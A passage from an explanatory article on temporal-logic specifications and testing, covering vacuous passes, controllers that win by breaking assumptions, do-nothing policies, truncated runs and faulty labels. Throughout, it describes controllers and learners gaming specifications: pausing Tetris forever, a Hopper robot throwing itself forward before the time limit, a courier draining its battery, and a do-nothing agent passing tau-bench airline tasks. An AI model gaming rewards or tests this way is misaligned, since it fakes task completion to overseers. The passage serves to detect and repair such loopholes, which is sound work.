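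Checking every part of a formula produces more such false alarms. Suppose the camera keeps sending requests to a correct arbiter, so grants never stop. Replacing "request" with "true" in G(request → F grant) gives G F grant, which the model also satisfies. "Request" is therefore irrelevant by the definition, although nothing is wrong with the arbiter or its rule.

At IBM, vacuous passes always revealed real problems, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, points to studies in which engineers did not consider every detected vacuity a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for a result of no interest.

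A single easy request is enough for a recorded test to pass the vacuity check. If somebody presses the courier's button once, with the robot already waiting beside the parcel and the addressee, the run no longer counts as vacuous, but it doesn't test how the robot handles a request from another floor or ten requests at once. A policy trained with a bonus for non-vacuous runs could exploit the same weakness by causing one easy request and avoiding all others. A tester can also require, for example, a minimum number of requests from different floors, but has to take such conditions from the intent behind the formula because the formula does not contain them.

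The check also does not identify why the trigger is missing. The log contains no requests whether the afternoon was quiet, a wire was broken or a courier was parked in front of the button.

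## Controllers that satisfy safety rules by doing nothing

A courier that parks in front of its request button prevents requests, so it never has a duty to deliver. In 2013, the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that avoided losing at Tetris in a similar way. The program took a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game, looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise during play, and searched for button presses that would raise them further. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the stack reached the top and never resumed.

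Murphy's program didn't use a temporal-logic formula, but its pause satisfies G ¬game_over because the game never ends. A paused game stays in one state, so the run is a lasso with a one-state loop. Pausing on the first move would also satisfy the formula. Anyone who wants a program to play Tetris also wants pieces to keep landing, but the formula doesn't require that.

Any rule that only forbids events has this weakness if the controller has a safe way of standing still. The courier's dock is one.

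### Winning by breaking an assumption

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a temporal-logic specification. Few controllers can meet their requirements in every possible environment. The courier, for example, can't deliver anything if every door stays shut forever. Engineers therefore write such specifications as an implication, assumptions → guarantees. The assumptions describe the environment ("every door opens again and again"), and the guarantees describe what the controller must do.

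An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a controller that can influence a specification's assumptions can satisfy the specification by making one of them fail, for instance by parking against a door so that it cannot open. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) points out that such a controller counts as correct. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2013) call such controllers anomalous. In a recorded test, by contrast, the left side may be false by chance because the trigger did not occur.

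Maoz and Ringert (2016) encountered the problem in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, with a Lego robot that had to keep carrying cargo between stations. They used GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas are implications. Each side of the implication may contain conditions on the first step, safety conditions on the current and next step, and liveness conditions of the form G F p. Synthesis is efficient for GR(1), but for full LTL it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

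An early version of the forklift specification contained these two assumptions:

- G(stopping → (station ↔ X station)): while the forklift stands still, its station sensor does not change.
- G(forward → F ¬station): if the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

To see how they interact, take a simplified guarantee, G F drop ("keep delivering cargo"), and a rule against dropping cargo at the station where the forklift picked it up. GR(1) has no direct way to write "whenever a, eventually b", so the second assumption needs a memory bit, here called "owed". It becomes true when the forklift drives forward on a station and stays true until the sensor shows that it has left. The assumption then becomes G F ¬owed. Now consider this run:

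| Step | Station sensor | Command | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at station | forward | true |
| 1 | still at station | stop | true |
| 2 and every later step | at station | stop | true |

The controller drives the forklift for one step, then stops it for good before it has cleared the station. By the first assumption, the sensor must then show "at station" forever, so "owed" never becomes false. The second assumption therefore fails, which makes the whole implication true and satisfies the specification even though the forklift has delivered nothing.

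The controller is exempt from the guarantee only because it drives forward for a single step. A forklift that never moves would violate the same specification. Since it never drives forward, the second assumption holds trivially. The first also holds, so the guarantee applies, and the forklift does not meet it.

Maoz and Ringert noticed the behaviour because the real robot sometimes stopped and did not continue. To find the cause, they had their tool label each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it, such as making progress towards a goal or preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. That worked for a controller with 80 states, but the final one for this variant had 3,412 states, too many to inspect by hand.

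They then rewrote the assumption. Another assumption in their final specification includes a suitable exception: a loaded forklift driving forward eventually finds a station *unless it stops or goes backward*. With a similar exception, the faulty assumption would read G(forward → F(¬station ∨ stopping)). Stopping forever would satisfy this assumption, so the controller would still have to make its deliveries.

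Faulty sensors can also break an assumption. In a second variant of the forklift, which ran without delays between steps, the sensor once reported a station that was not there. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station. This violated the assumption that the reading stays the same while the forklift stands still, and the controller went into an endless loop of stopping. In another case, an unstable distance reading broke an assumption about the number of obstacles, and the forklift then kept driving forward without stopping for them. A broken assumption can therefore lead a controller to violate its safety rules as well as fail to make its deliveries.

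### Checking whether a controller can break its assumptions

A specification is well-separated if no controller can force the environment to violate the assumptions. The check for this reuses the synthesis algorithm. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe it as follows:

1. Keep the assumptions and remove all the guarantees.
2. Add one impossible guarantee, G F false.
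3. Ask whether the controller can win from any state that the environment's rules allow it to reach.

The guarantee is impossible to meet, so a controller can win only by making an assumption fail. In the forklift example, the controller can force a win from step 1 of the table, when the forklift has driven forward but is still on the station. It can't force a win from the start, because the forklift might clear the station in one step. The defect would therefore appear in a simulator only if the forklift were slow.

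Removing either assumption fixes the defect. Without the first, the sensor reading could change while the forklift stands still, and without the second, nothing would require the forklift to leave. The two assumptions therefore form a core, a minimal set that causes the problem. The tools for the specification language *Spectra* (2019) can highlight such a core in the editor and compute a strategy that forces the violation.

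In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert ran their check on 79 specifications and found that the defect was common. Conner and colleagues ran it on 17 versions of a small specification for a coffee machine and found two that were not well-separated. Each check took less than a millisecond of the roughly 200 milliseconds needed to build a controller. Both defective versions still produced working controllers, so a failed check is a warning about the specification and doesn't prove that a particular controller misbehaves.

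A controller can sabotage only assumptions that depend on its own actions. This matters when engineers repair a specification. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, consider an arbiter that must eventually answer every request but may not grant access while it is inactive. The original assumption, G active, fails as soon as someone locks the arbiter. They discuss two weaker replacements:

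- G(grant → active): the arbiter may be inactive only when it is granting nothing.
- G F active: the arbiter always becomes active again.

Suppose the arbiter stays inactive forever while a request is open. Under the first replacement, a controller that grants nothing keeps the assumption true but fails to answer the request as required. A controller that grants access makes the assumption false and so satisfies the implication, even though it breaks the rule against granting while inactive. The controller can therefore win only by breaking the assumption. The second replacement doesn't mention grants, so the controller can't influence it. The controller can wait for the arbiter to become active and then answer.

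### A robot that keeps busy without finishing

Conner and colleagues found a less obvious form of inaction in a simulated household robot. The robot had to fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on a dining table. Its actions could fail, so the specification needed an assumption that repeated attempts would eventually succeed.

One way to write this uses a "pending" flag for each action. The flag becomes true when the robot starts the action and stays true until the action succeeds. For moving, the assumption is

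G F(move_pending → X move_completed).

This assumption is meant to express that a robot that keeps trying to move will eventually succeed. But the controller decides whether the robot tries again. If a move fails and the robot never tries again, the flag stays true forever and no later move can succeed. This makes the assumption false, so the controller no longer has to finish the delivery.

In one version, synthesis produced a controller with this fault. It could enter a three-state loop in which the robot kept repeating the "place item" action, sometimes successfully, and never tried to move again. No transition led out of the loop, and none of its states counted as finished. Checking for an idle robot would not have detected the loop, because the robot was constantly active.

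To find such loops, Conner and colleagues built an auditor that examines the finished controller as a graph. It groups states that can all reach one another, then looks for a group where the controller can circle forever and can no longer reach the goal. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions. Their largest controller had 677 states. The auditor blocks a controller with such a trap, while a failed well-separation check only produces a warning.

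They also tried moving the allowance for failures from the assumptions to the guarantee, which then reads G F(goal ∨ failed attempt). The controller can no longer satisfy the specification by breaking an assumption about success. This version, without pending flags, was the only one that yielded executable controllers in all six of their comparisons under both ways of encoding the actions. However, a robot whose attempts keep failing forever also satisfies the formula without ever reaching the goal, so the formula guarantees that the robot reaches the goal only if the number of failures is finite.

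### Synthesis methods that avoid empty victories

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* explains why adding a clause such as "do not break the assumptions" to the formula doesn't work in general. The environment must still be able to meet its assumptions at every point, whatever has happened so far. A trace records what the environment did but not what it could have done, so no condition on individual traces can express this requirement. The paper therefore changes the synthesis algorithm to exclude strategies that win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions.

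Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize controllers that never force the environment to violate the assumptions, even where the specification allows it. Either method would prevent the forklift from stopping on its station for good. Neither helps with G ¬collision, because a courier that stays on its dock meets the only guarantee without causing any assumption to be violated.

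*Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) instead addresses the guarantees, proposing a synthesis method for avoiding systems that satisfy their specification only vacuously, such as a courier that blocks its own button.

For the rule G(collision → X stationary), however, the owner hopes for a vacuous pass, in which the courier never collides, but such a method would look for a courier that sometimes does. The engineer still has to decide which parts of the formula should matter.

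### The cheapest test: a policy that does nothing

A tester without a formal model can run a policy that takes no action and check whether it satisfies the specification. For the courier, the tester leaves the robot on its dock, presses the button and checks the formula. If the formula is only G ¬collision and nothing else in the building moves, one run is enough. The courier's state repeats at once, so the rest of the infinite run is known and the formula holds forever.

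This test doesn't need a person to judge the behaviour, because the tester knows before the run that a courier that ignores every request is unwanted. If that courier passes, the result points to a gap in the specification. The run has to include a request, because a good courier might also stay on its dock when no requests come in.

A do-nothing policy can pass some tasks in benchmarks for language-model agents. τ-bench, which uses no temporal logic, simulates customer-service tasks and judges an agent largely by the final contents of a database. Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct database is the unchanged one, and an agent that does nothing gets credit without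 refusing the request.

The searches from earlier sections are less effective at detecting this loophole. When a falsifier tests the parked courier against G ¬collision, robustness is the distance to the nearest object. If nothing else moves, that distance is the same for every pattern of button presses, so the optimizer has no differences in robustness to guide its search and reports no violation. If the falsifier also controls people pushing trolleys, it might find one who runs into the dock. That would be a real violation, but the fix would be to move the dock, and a courier parked at a better dock would pass.

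Lasso search finds nothing either, because the loop in which the courier stands still satisfies the formula.

A learner trained on the specification can find the loophole, and the reward often strongly favors it. If the only reward is a penalty for collisions, staying on the dock gets the maximum score. Adding a reward for deliveries may not be enough at first. Suppose a delivery scores 1, a collision scores −100 and ends the trip, and an untrained courier collides on 5 percent of its trips. Its average score per trip is then 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, while staying on the dock scores 0. Driving scores better than staying only once the collision rate falls below about 1 percent. A courier that learns to stay put stops gathering the experience that might have lowered its collision rate that far.

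When training ends in this way, the specification may still be sound, because a skilled courier would earn more by delivering. Comparing the trained policy with the do-nothing policy reveals the inaction whether the reward or the training is at fault. The reward is at fault if doing nothing earns as much as the best possible courier would, and the training is at fault if it earns less.

### Where the do-nothing test fails

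A specification can rule out complete inaction and still allow behavior that is almost as useless. For example, a forklift that never moves violates the forklift specification, but one that drives for a single step may satisfy it. The test would also have missed the household robot, because its loop was full of actions.

If the rules also require activity, a controller can still satisfy them by doing only the minimum required. In the table, times are in minutes, and each test starts with one request. Both couriers avoid every collision.

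| Requirement added to G ¬collision | Courier that never leaves its dock | Courier that drives round the dock for a minute and parks again |
|---|---|---|
| none | no violation | no violation |
| G(request → F[0,60] moving) | violation after an hour | no violation |
| G(request → F delivered) | undecided, however long the test | undecided, however long the test |
| G(request → F[0,10] delivered) | violation after ten minutes | violation after ten minutes |

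A tester can extend the method with a few other useless policies, such as circling the dock, repeating the last action or acting at random. These tests cover only the behaviours that someone thought to include.

Doing nothing is also sometimes correct. The specification for Maoz and Ringert's forklift requires it to stop moving and leave its fork alone while an emergency switch is on, so a do-nothing policy correctly passes a test of that rule. To catch a policy that wrongly does nothing, the tester has to choose situations that call for action, based on the intended behavior rather than the formula.

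Exceptions for justified inaction can create loopholes of their own. The forklift's main goal is

G F(drop ∨ emergency ∨ low_obstacle),

because the forklift can't deliver while someone holds the switch down or an obstacle blocks its way. But G F only requires one of the three events to keep recurring. If someone presses the switch for a second every morning, the forklift satisfies this clause without ever delivering anything, even though it is free to work for the rest of each day.

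### What it costs to require action

The natural fix for inaction is to add an "eventually" clause, which closes the loophole in principle. For Tetris, the clause could be G F piece_lands, which a permanent pause violates. For the courier, it could be G(request → F delivered), which a permanently parked courier violates once a request arrives.

Before the repair, one run of the do-nothing policy was enough to expose the gap in G ¬game_over. After it, the policy violates the added clause by postponing its duty forever, but no finite test of behaviour alone can show that. An owner who adds the clause and keeps using the same falsifier may therefore still see "no violation found" for a courier whose behaviour has not changed.

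The clause does not reliably fix the problem for a learner either because, as with the mailbox courier, a policy that eventually stops delivering may earn almost the same reward as one that keeps delivering.

A deadline makes inaction detectable again, as the last row of the table shows, if the owner can choose a time limit that suits every request. But the deadline can conflict with the safety rule. If a crowd blocks the corridor for eleven minutes, the courier can't both deliver within ten minutes and avoid a collision. A learned controller may then collide with someone to meet the deadline, and a synthesis tool will report that no controller exists unless the engineer adds an assumption that crowds disperse in time. The courier must not be able to affect whether that assumption holds, or it could satisfy the specification without delivering by keeping the crowd in place.

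If the controller is a finite graph, as it is after synthesis, the owner can keep the open-ended clause and check the graph instead of running tests. Conner and colleagues' auditor would flag a courier that can enter a loop from which it can never deliver. But if some transition leads from the loop to a delivery, the auditor passes the courier, even if the courier never takes that transition and circles forever.

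## Runs that end too soon: what truncation hides

An owner without such a graph must judge the courier from recorded runs, all of which end at some point. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. The courier has answered every earlier request when someone presses the button at step 95, and the parcel is still on its way at step 100. Whether this run passes depends on what the checker assumes about later steps.

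### Weak, strong and neutral views

A trace is truncated if it stops although the system could have gone on. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, define three ways to judge such a trace, which differ only when the early stop leaves the verdict in doubt:

- The weak view resolves doubt as "true". A formula passes if nothing has gone wrong so far.
- The strong view resolves doubt as "false". A formula passes only if everything it needs has already happened.
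- The neutral view asks for as much evidence as a finite trace can reasonably give. F a needs a step where a holds, and G a needs a to hold at every recorded step.

The weak view suits a monitor that can't control how long a test lasts, since a request may still be open only because the test ended too early. The strong view suits a test that should continue until the courier has met every obligation.

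The weak and strong views differ on the empty trace that remains after the last step, which satisfies every formula in the weak view and none in the strong view. To evaluate F delivered at step 95, a checker looks for a delivery at steps 95 to 100 and then in the empty trace. If there is no delivery by step 100, the formula is true in the weak view, where the empty trace counts as a delivery, and false in the strong view. Negation switches between the two views, because ¬a is certain only if a is not even weakly true.

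A monitor with three verdicts would output a question mark for the courier's rule forever. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) therefore splits the question mark into "presumably true" and "presumably false". *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) calls these verdicts temporary satisfaction and temporary violation. The trace so far satisfies or violates the formula, but a continuation could change that.

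For the courier's 100 steps, with deadlines counted in steps and no collisions, the verdicts are:

| Requirement | Weak | Neutral | Strong | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬collision | true | true | false | presumably true |
| G(request → F delivered) | true | false | false | presumably false |
| G(request → F[0,10] delivered) | true | false | false | presumably false |
| G(request → F[0,3] delivered) | false | false | false | false |

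Only the verdict in the last row is final, because the three-step deadline passed at step 98. Under the strong view, even the collision rule fails, since no finite trace can show that a collision will never happen.

Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider point out that the four-valued monitor can also report "presumably true" for every prefix of a run that violates the formula. Suppose the courier should eventually settle at one of two docks (F G dock1 ∨ F G dock2) but moves from one to the other at every step. Wherever the recording stops, the courier is at one of the docks and counts as having settled there, although the infinite run violates the formula because the courier never stays at either dock.

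### Misreading the last step

Familiar formulas can change meaning on a finite trace. G F mailbox normally requires the courier to visit the mailbox infinitely often. In the neutral view, it only requires the courier to be there at the last step, because that visit is still ahead at every earlier step. If the trace ends at step 100, a courier that visits only at step 100 passes, while one that visits at steps 9, 19 and so on up to 99 fails. F G mailbox normally requires the courier to stay at the mailbox from some point on, but here it also requires only that the courier be there at the last step, so the two formulas become equivalent.

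In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues used this pair of formulas in a survey that contrasts the two logics. Asked to translate English sentences into formulas, two classes of students were wrong 21 and 25 percent of the time. A group recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logic was wrong 34 percent of the time, though some of its members answered later or may have been colleagues of attendees. The groups did not all answer the same number of questions, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they show that expertise does not prevent such mistakes.

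Two kinds of error concern the end of the trace. Some respondents wrote formulas that required too many or too few steps. Others tried to mark the last step in standard LTL with a formula meaning "there is no next step", but standard LTL traces are infinite, so there is always a next step.

Someone writing a specification may also want finite traces. In an example by Greenman and colleagues, a philosopher who wants ice cream must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) expresses this without a separate deadline. Because the end of the trace is then the deadline, anything that can end the trace early can also move the deadline.

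### Runs that are really over

De Giacomo and colleagues study business processes, which people expect to finish. Once such a process is over, a temporary violation becomes final. The same holds for a courier with a flat battery that nobody will recharge, because no delivery can follow. Eisner and colleagues mention a common convention of repeating the last state forever. This turns the courier's run into a lasso whose loop is a single dead state with an open request, which violates the delivery rule.

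The same convention would produce a false alarm on the run that a tester stopped at step 100, because the courier was still driving. The log therefore has to record why the run ended. A run with no delivery by its last step violates the requirement if the system stopped for good, but the result is undecided if only the recording stopped.

### How long a run has to be

A program can calculate how much of a run may be needed to evaluate a formula with time bounds. This is the formula's horizon, the latest moment that can affect its verdict, counted from the moment of evaluation. The rules resemble those for effective intervals in the vacuity check, but the calculation starts from the innermost parts of the formula and works outward. A proposition has horizon 0, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged. "And", "or" and "implies" take the larger of their two parts' horizons, while G[l,u] and F[l,u]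 add u to the horizon of the formula inside them.

Take AT5_4, the rule that the car transmission must stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it:

G[0,30]((¬g4 ∧ ○g4) → ○G[0,2.5] g4)

The left side of the implication has a horizon of 0.1 seconds, from the ○. The right side has a horizon of 2.6 seconds, with 2.5 from the G and 0.1 from the ○ before it. The implication takes the larger of the two, and the outer G adds 30 seconds, for a total of 32.6 seconds. Khandait and colleagues list a minimum simulation time of 33 seconds for this model.

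Another of their requirements concerns a neural network that keeps a levitating magnet near a reference position. Whenever the magnet is too far off between seconds 1 and 37, it must return within tolerance at most two seconds later and stay there for a full second. The horizon is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, which equals the simulation time.

Only one of the competition's requirements, AFC27, has a horizon longer than its model's minimum simulation time. It applies to the fuel-control model and limits the error in the air-fuel mixture for up to five seconds after any sudden throttle movement between seconds 11 and 50. Its horizon is therefore 55 seconds, but the minimum run is 51. The gap is probably harmless because the input consists of ten constant throttle segments over 50 seconds, so the last jump comes at second 45 and the error limit that follows it ends at second 50. If the throttle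 could jump at second 49, a 51-second run would end before the limit could be fully checked.

### A gear change at second 32

Suppose an engineer shortens the transmission runs from 33 to 31 seconds to save computing time. In one 33-second run, the car shifts into fourth gear at 29.95 seconds and drops back to third at 32. The rule applies because the shift falls within the first 30 seconds, and the full run violates it because the car should have held fourth gear until at least 32.45.

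Dokhanchi and colleagues use a definition that clips every interval to the recorded trace. When the recording stops at 31 seconds, "fourth gear for 2.5 seconds" becomes "fourth gear until the recording stops", and the car meets that condition. The robustness is the same as for a car that stays in fourth gear forever after shifting into it, so the optimizer cannot detect from the verdict or the robustness that anything is missing.

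Clipping can hide violations of "always" and also create false violations of "eventually" in the same test. Under the ten-step deadline, the request at step 95 produces a false counterexample if the run is clipped before a delivery that would have come at step 102. The same happens under the rule without a deadline when a request is still open at the end of the clipped run but would have been met later.

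Nested operators can hide violations too. If a recording stops just as the magnet's position crosses the reference, the requirement "within tolerance for a full second" covers only that instant, so a magnet that swings past the target counts as settled.

### Ending a run to escape a duty

Hardware engineers sometimes use the weak view deliberately. A reset cancels whatever a circuit still had to do, so some specification languages have an operator that accepts a run if nothing had gone wrong before the reset. The version by Eisner and colleagues discards everything after the reset. An arbiter that can trigger its own reset could therefore satisfy G(request → F grant) by resetting once and never granting anything. If only the environment can trigger the reset, the arbiter can't use this loophole.

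Reinforcement learning has a similar convention. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual treatment of an ending as a move into a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero. If all other future rewards are negative, zero is the best reward available. Suppose the courier receives a reward of −1 for every step that a request is open. A delivery takes 30 steps, for a total of −30. Pushing against a wall drains the battery and ends the run after 5 steps, for a total of −5. A learner that maximizes this reward will drain the battery, and the log will contain a request that was open for only five steps.

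In one documented case, a Go adversary beat KataGo by passing. It gained from the early ending because it could have lost its stray stones if play had continued.

### Pushing trouble past the time limit

An agent can also gain from an ending it doesn't control if it knows when the ending will come. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where it gets a reward of −1 at every further step. Jumping at the last step of the episode therefore earns a total of 1, and jumping one step earlier earns 0. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to jump at the last step, while one that can't does best to stay in A.

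They found the same behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a rule such as G ¬fallen would hold at every recorded step.

This is a good strategy for a race that really ends at step 300, and Pardo and colleagues present it that way. It becomes a loophole when the designer wants a robot that can keep hopping and uses the limit only to keep training runs short.

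Duties with deadlines give the courier a similar opportunity. With a ten-step deadline and a penalty only for missing it, a request at step 91 or later can't lead to a penalty before step 100, so a courier with a clock has no reason to answer it. If requests arrive evenly, these late ones make up a tenth of the total, and would make up half in 20-step episodes.

A time limit can also lead an agent to break a safety rule. In another example by Pardo and colleagues, a driver stuck behind a slow queue can wait, with a 50 percent chance of moving up one slot, or overtake, with an 80 percent chance of moving up and a 10 percent chance of a crash. When the driver is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking gives the better chance of reaching it in time, 80 percent against 50. With two steps left, waiting first is better, at 90 percent against 88, assuming a failed attempt without a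 crash leaves the car where it was. The driver therefore risks a crash only when time is nearly up, and tests with a longer limit might rarely show this behavior.

### Mistaking a time limit for the end of the world

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from the reward r that follows and the estimated value v(s′) of the next state s′. The target for the estimate is r + γv(s′), or just r if the run has ended. Pardo and colleagues observed that programmers commonly use just r when the time limit stops a run. This counts any reward that could have come after the cutoff as zero.

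When a courier is halfway along the corridor, its estimated value sometimes includes a later delivery and sometimes doesn't, depending on when the clock runs out, so the learned value is a blend of the two. Treating the time limit as the end of the task also removes any penalty that falls after the limit. For example, a courier that should keep visiting the mailbox but trains in 100-step episodes receives no penalty for driving into the locked storeroom at step 100.

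The remedy, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, is to keep r + γv(s′) as the target when only the time limit stopped the run. They compared three learners on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move cost 1 and episodes lasted at most three steps:

- The standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
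- The learner with a clock stayed where it was if no goal was within reach.
- The learner with the corrected target headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy without a time limit.

On Hopper, the corrected learner trained on episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. It also clearly outperformed the standard learner at pushing a cube to a series of targets, where training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000.

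This correction accounts for what happens after the cut, but only through the learner's own estimates. If the training data never include what happens after step 100 of a run, and no training run starts from a similar state, those estimates can't reflect that the storeroom door locks.

### Checking whether the ending mattered

The check that takes the least computation compares each run's length with the formula's horizon. It needs no simulation, but it would flag every 31-second run under AT5_4, including many whose verdict is already certain.

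Evaluating the formula in both the weak and the strong view is more precise. If both views give the same verdict, no continuation can change it. If the verdicts differ, the recording is too short for this method to settle the formula. The transmission model outputs one sample every hundredth of a second, so a checker can treat each time bound as a number of steps.

| Car in a 31-second recording | Horizon check | Weak | Strong |
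|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts into fourth at 10 s and stays there | too short | true | true |
| Shifts into fourth at 29.95 s, still there at 31 s | too short | true | false |
| Shifts into fourth at 29.95 s, drops out at 30.5 s | too short | false | false |

Only the middle car needs a longer simulation, and two more seconds are enough.

The comparison can miss a violation that is already certain. Eisner and colleagues give the example of a trigger that creates an impossible duty, such as G(request → F(delivered ∧ ¬delivered)). Any run with a request violates this formula, but the weak view accepts every finite trace because it doesn't check whether the duty can be met. A monitor that looks for bad prefixes would report the violation at the first request.

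A tester can also expose the hopping robot's fall by running the same policy for longer, but the policy's inputs must not reveal the extension. If the tester raises the limit from 300 to 600 steps and the clock shows 300 steps remaining at the old finish, the robot may keep hopping and throw itself forward at the new one. The tester should leave the old countdown in place and let the simulator continue after it reaches zero. If the agent can end the run itself, the simulator also has to continue past that ending where this makes sense. For example, a game program can ignore a pass and continue the game, but continuing makes no sense when a flat battery has stopped the courier.

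### Why unbounded duties escape these checks

The courier's ten-step rule, G(request → F[0,10] delivered), has no finite horizon because the outer G has no time limit, but the part that applies to each request has a horizon of ten steps. A tester can therefore judge every request up to step 90 of a 100-step run, and either ignore later requests or block new ones for the last ten steps.

In *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019) build a monitor on a similar division. It first computes the truth of the bounded parts, then passes the results to an automaton that handles the unbounded remainder. Almost all earlier monitors for such logics had some restriction, and many accepted only bounded future operators.

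G(request → F delivered) has no bounded part that a tester can judge separately. Its weak verdict is "true" and its strong verdict "false" on every finite trace, so the tester can't tell from their disagreement whether the courier is slow, stuck or between requests. Running the policy for longer may show that an open request is delivered, but not that every later request will be. If the request stays open, the tester still can't distinguish a slow courier from one that will never deliver, as with the two arbiters.

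## Labels that misreport the world

Running a courier for longer does not help if its labels are wrong. In the scanner trick, the scanner at the addressee's door registers a delivery, but the courier keeps the parcel. The labels then show that the courier has met even a ten-minute deadline, so the trick needs neither deferral nor truncation.

### Why a search that reads only labels misses the trick

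A labelling function gives many different states of the building the same label. Suppose run A ends with the parcel on the desk and run B ends with it back inside the courier, and both produce the labels {request}, {}, {delivered}, then {} forever. A program that reads only labels receives the same input for both runs, so it must treat them alike:

- A falsifier computes the same positive robustness for A and B and records both as passes.
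- In lasso search, the automaton for the negated formula cannot stay in "open" once it reads "delivered", so run B contains no violating loop. If the model's courier played the trick every time, the search would return a proof that the delivery rule holds.
- A reward machine pays the same for both runs. If B is quicker, a learner has a reason to prefer it.

Run B also passes the checks from the previous sections. It contains a request, so it is not vacuous, and under both the weak and strong views, a delivery followed the request.

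A proposition's place in the formula determines which labelling errors help a bad courier. A false "delivered" marks a duty as fulfilled when the courier has not carried it out, a missing "request" removes a duty, and a missing "collision" hides a violation. The opposite errors only make a good courier look worse than it is.

### A detector that errs once in a hundred steps

Suppose a camera on the courier replaces the scanner, and at each step it wrongly reports a delivery with a probability of 1 percent, independently of all other steps. If the courier stays on its dock for 300 steps, the chance of at least one false report is

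1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The chance of a false delivery report passes one half after 69 steps. If the courier waits forever, a false report follows every request with probability 1, so the labels satisfy G(request → F delivered) almost surely even though no parcel ever moves.

This is still random error, because a courier that sets off with the parcel receives false reports just as often. It becomes an exploit when training favours a behaviour because of the error. Suppose a real delivery takes 300 steps, each step of driving subtracts 0.001 from the reward, and the first "delivered" label adds 1 and ends the run. With correct labels, driving earns 0.7 and parking earns 0. With the faulty camera, the driving courier covers 95 steps on average before the run ends and earns about 0.90. The parked courier earns 1, so a learner will park.

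Errors tied to a place require a different exploit. Suppose the camera is correct at 99 of 100 spots in the building, but at the last one a poster always looks like a completed delivery. The error rate averaged over the spots is again 1 percent. Waiting on the dock now achieves nothing, but a courier that drives to the poster gets the delivery label every time.

The two kinds of error also need different repairs. Requiring two positive readings in a row cuts the parked courier's chance of success within 300 steps from 95 to about 3 percent if the errors are independent, but it does not prevent the errors caused by the poster. A tester who measures the camera's error rate on ordinary deliveries may find it close to zero because ordinary couriers rarely pass the poster, but a policy that chooses its own route can raise that rate by going there.

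### Wrong labels with a true reward

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained agents that had to act on unreliable labels. Their agents did not know for certain which state the reward machine was in, but the reward during training came from the true labels. They compared three ways of estimating the machine's state:

- The naive method takes the most likely value of each label as fact.
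- Independent updating keeps a probability for each state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling estimates the state from the whole history, which allows for readings that repeat the same error.

One test environment was a small mine where a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some cells held worthless iron pyrite, and the robot knew only an estimated chance of gold for each cell. The naive robot typically dug at a nearby pyrite cell with an estimate of 60 percent and went straight to the depot. With independent updating, the robot dug in the same places repeatedly. At a cell with an estimate of 30 percent, a second dig raises the robot's estimated chance of having gold to 51 percent, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7^k. This is the same calculation as for the parked courier, but it is wrong here because a cell that held no gold at the first dig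 never will.

In another environment, a robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot cannot see whether it is from outside the kitchen. Independent updating treats every time step as a new one-in-three chance that a chore is done. After ten steps in the foyer, the estimated probability that all three are done is therefore about 95 percent, when the true probability is one in 27. The robot wandered around outside and never did the chores.

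A third robot fetched a package along a road with a traffic light. It had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light while reversing. With the naive method, the robot learned to reverse through the junction, even on red. Because the light was red less than half the time, the method treated every crossing as violation-free.

These robots gained no reward from the wrong labels, although their behavior resembles exploitation. Delivering pyrite to the depot earned no reward, and running a red light still brought a penalty. Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of detector does not affect which policy is best in their setting. Detector errors can make that policy harder to learn, but they give the agent no reason to seek them out.

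An agent trained on the true reward can even learn to avoid unreliable labels. In a fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the labels were least certain near the distance that counted as touching. All three methods produced effective policies, although the first two estimated the machine's state poorly on randomly generated runs. Li and colleagues think the trained car could reduce the uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar.

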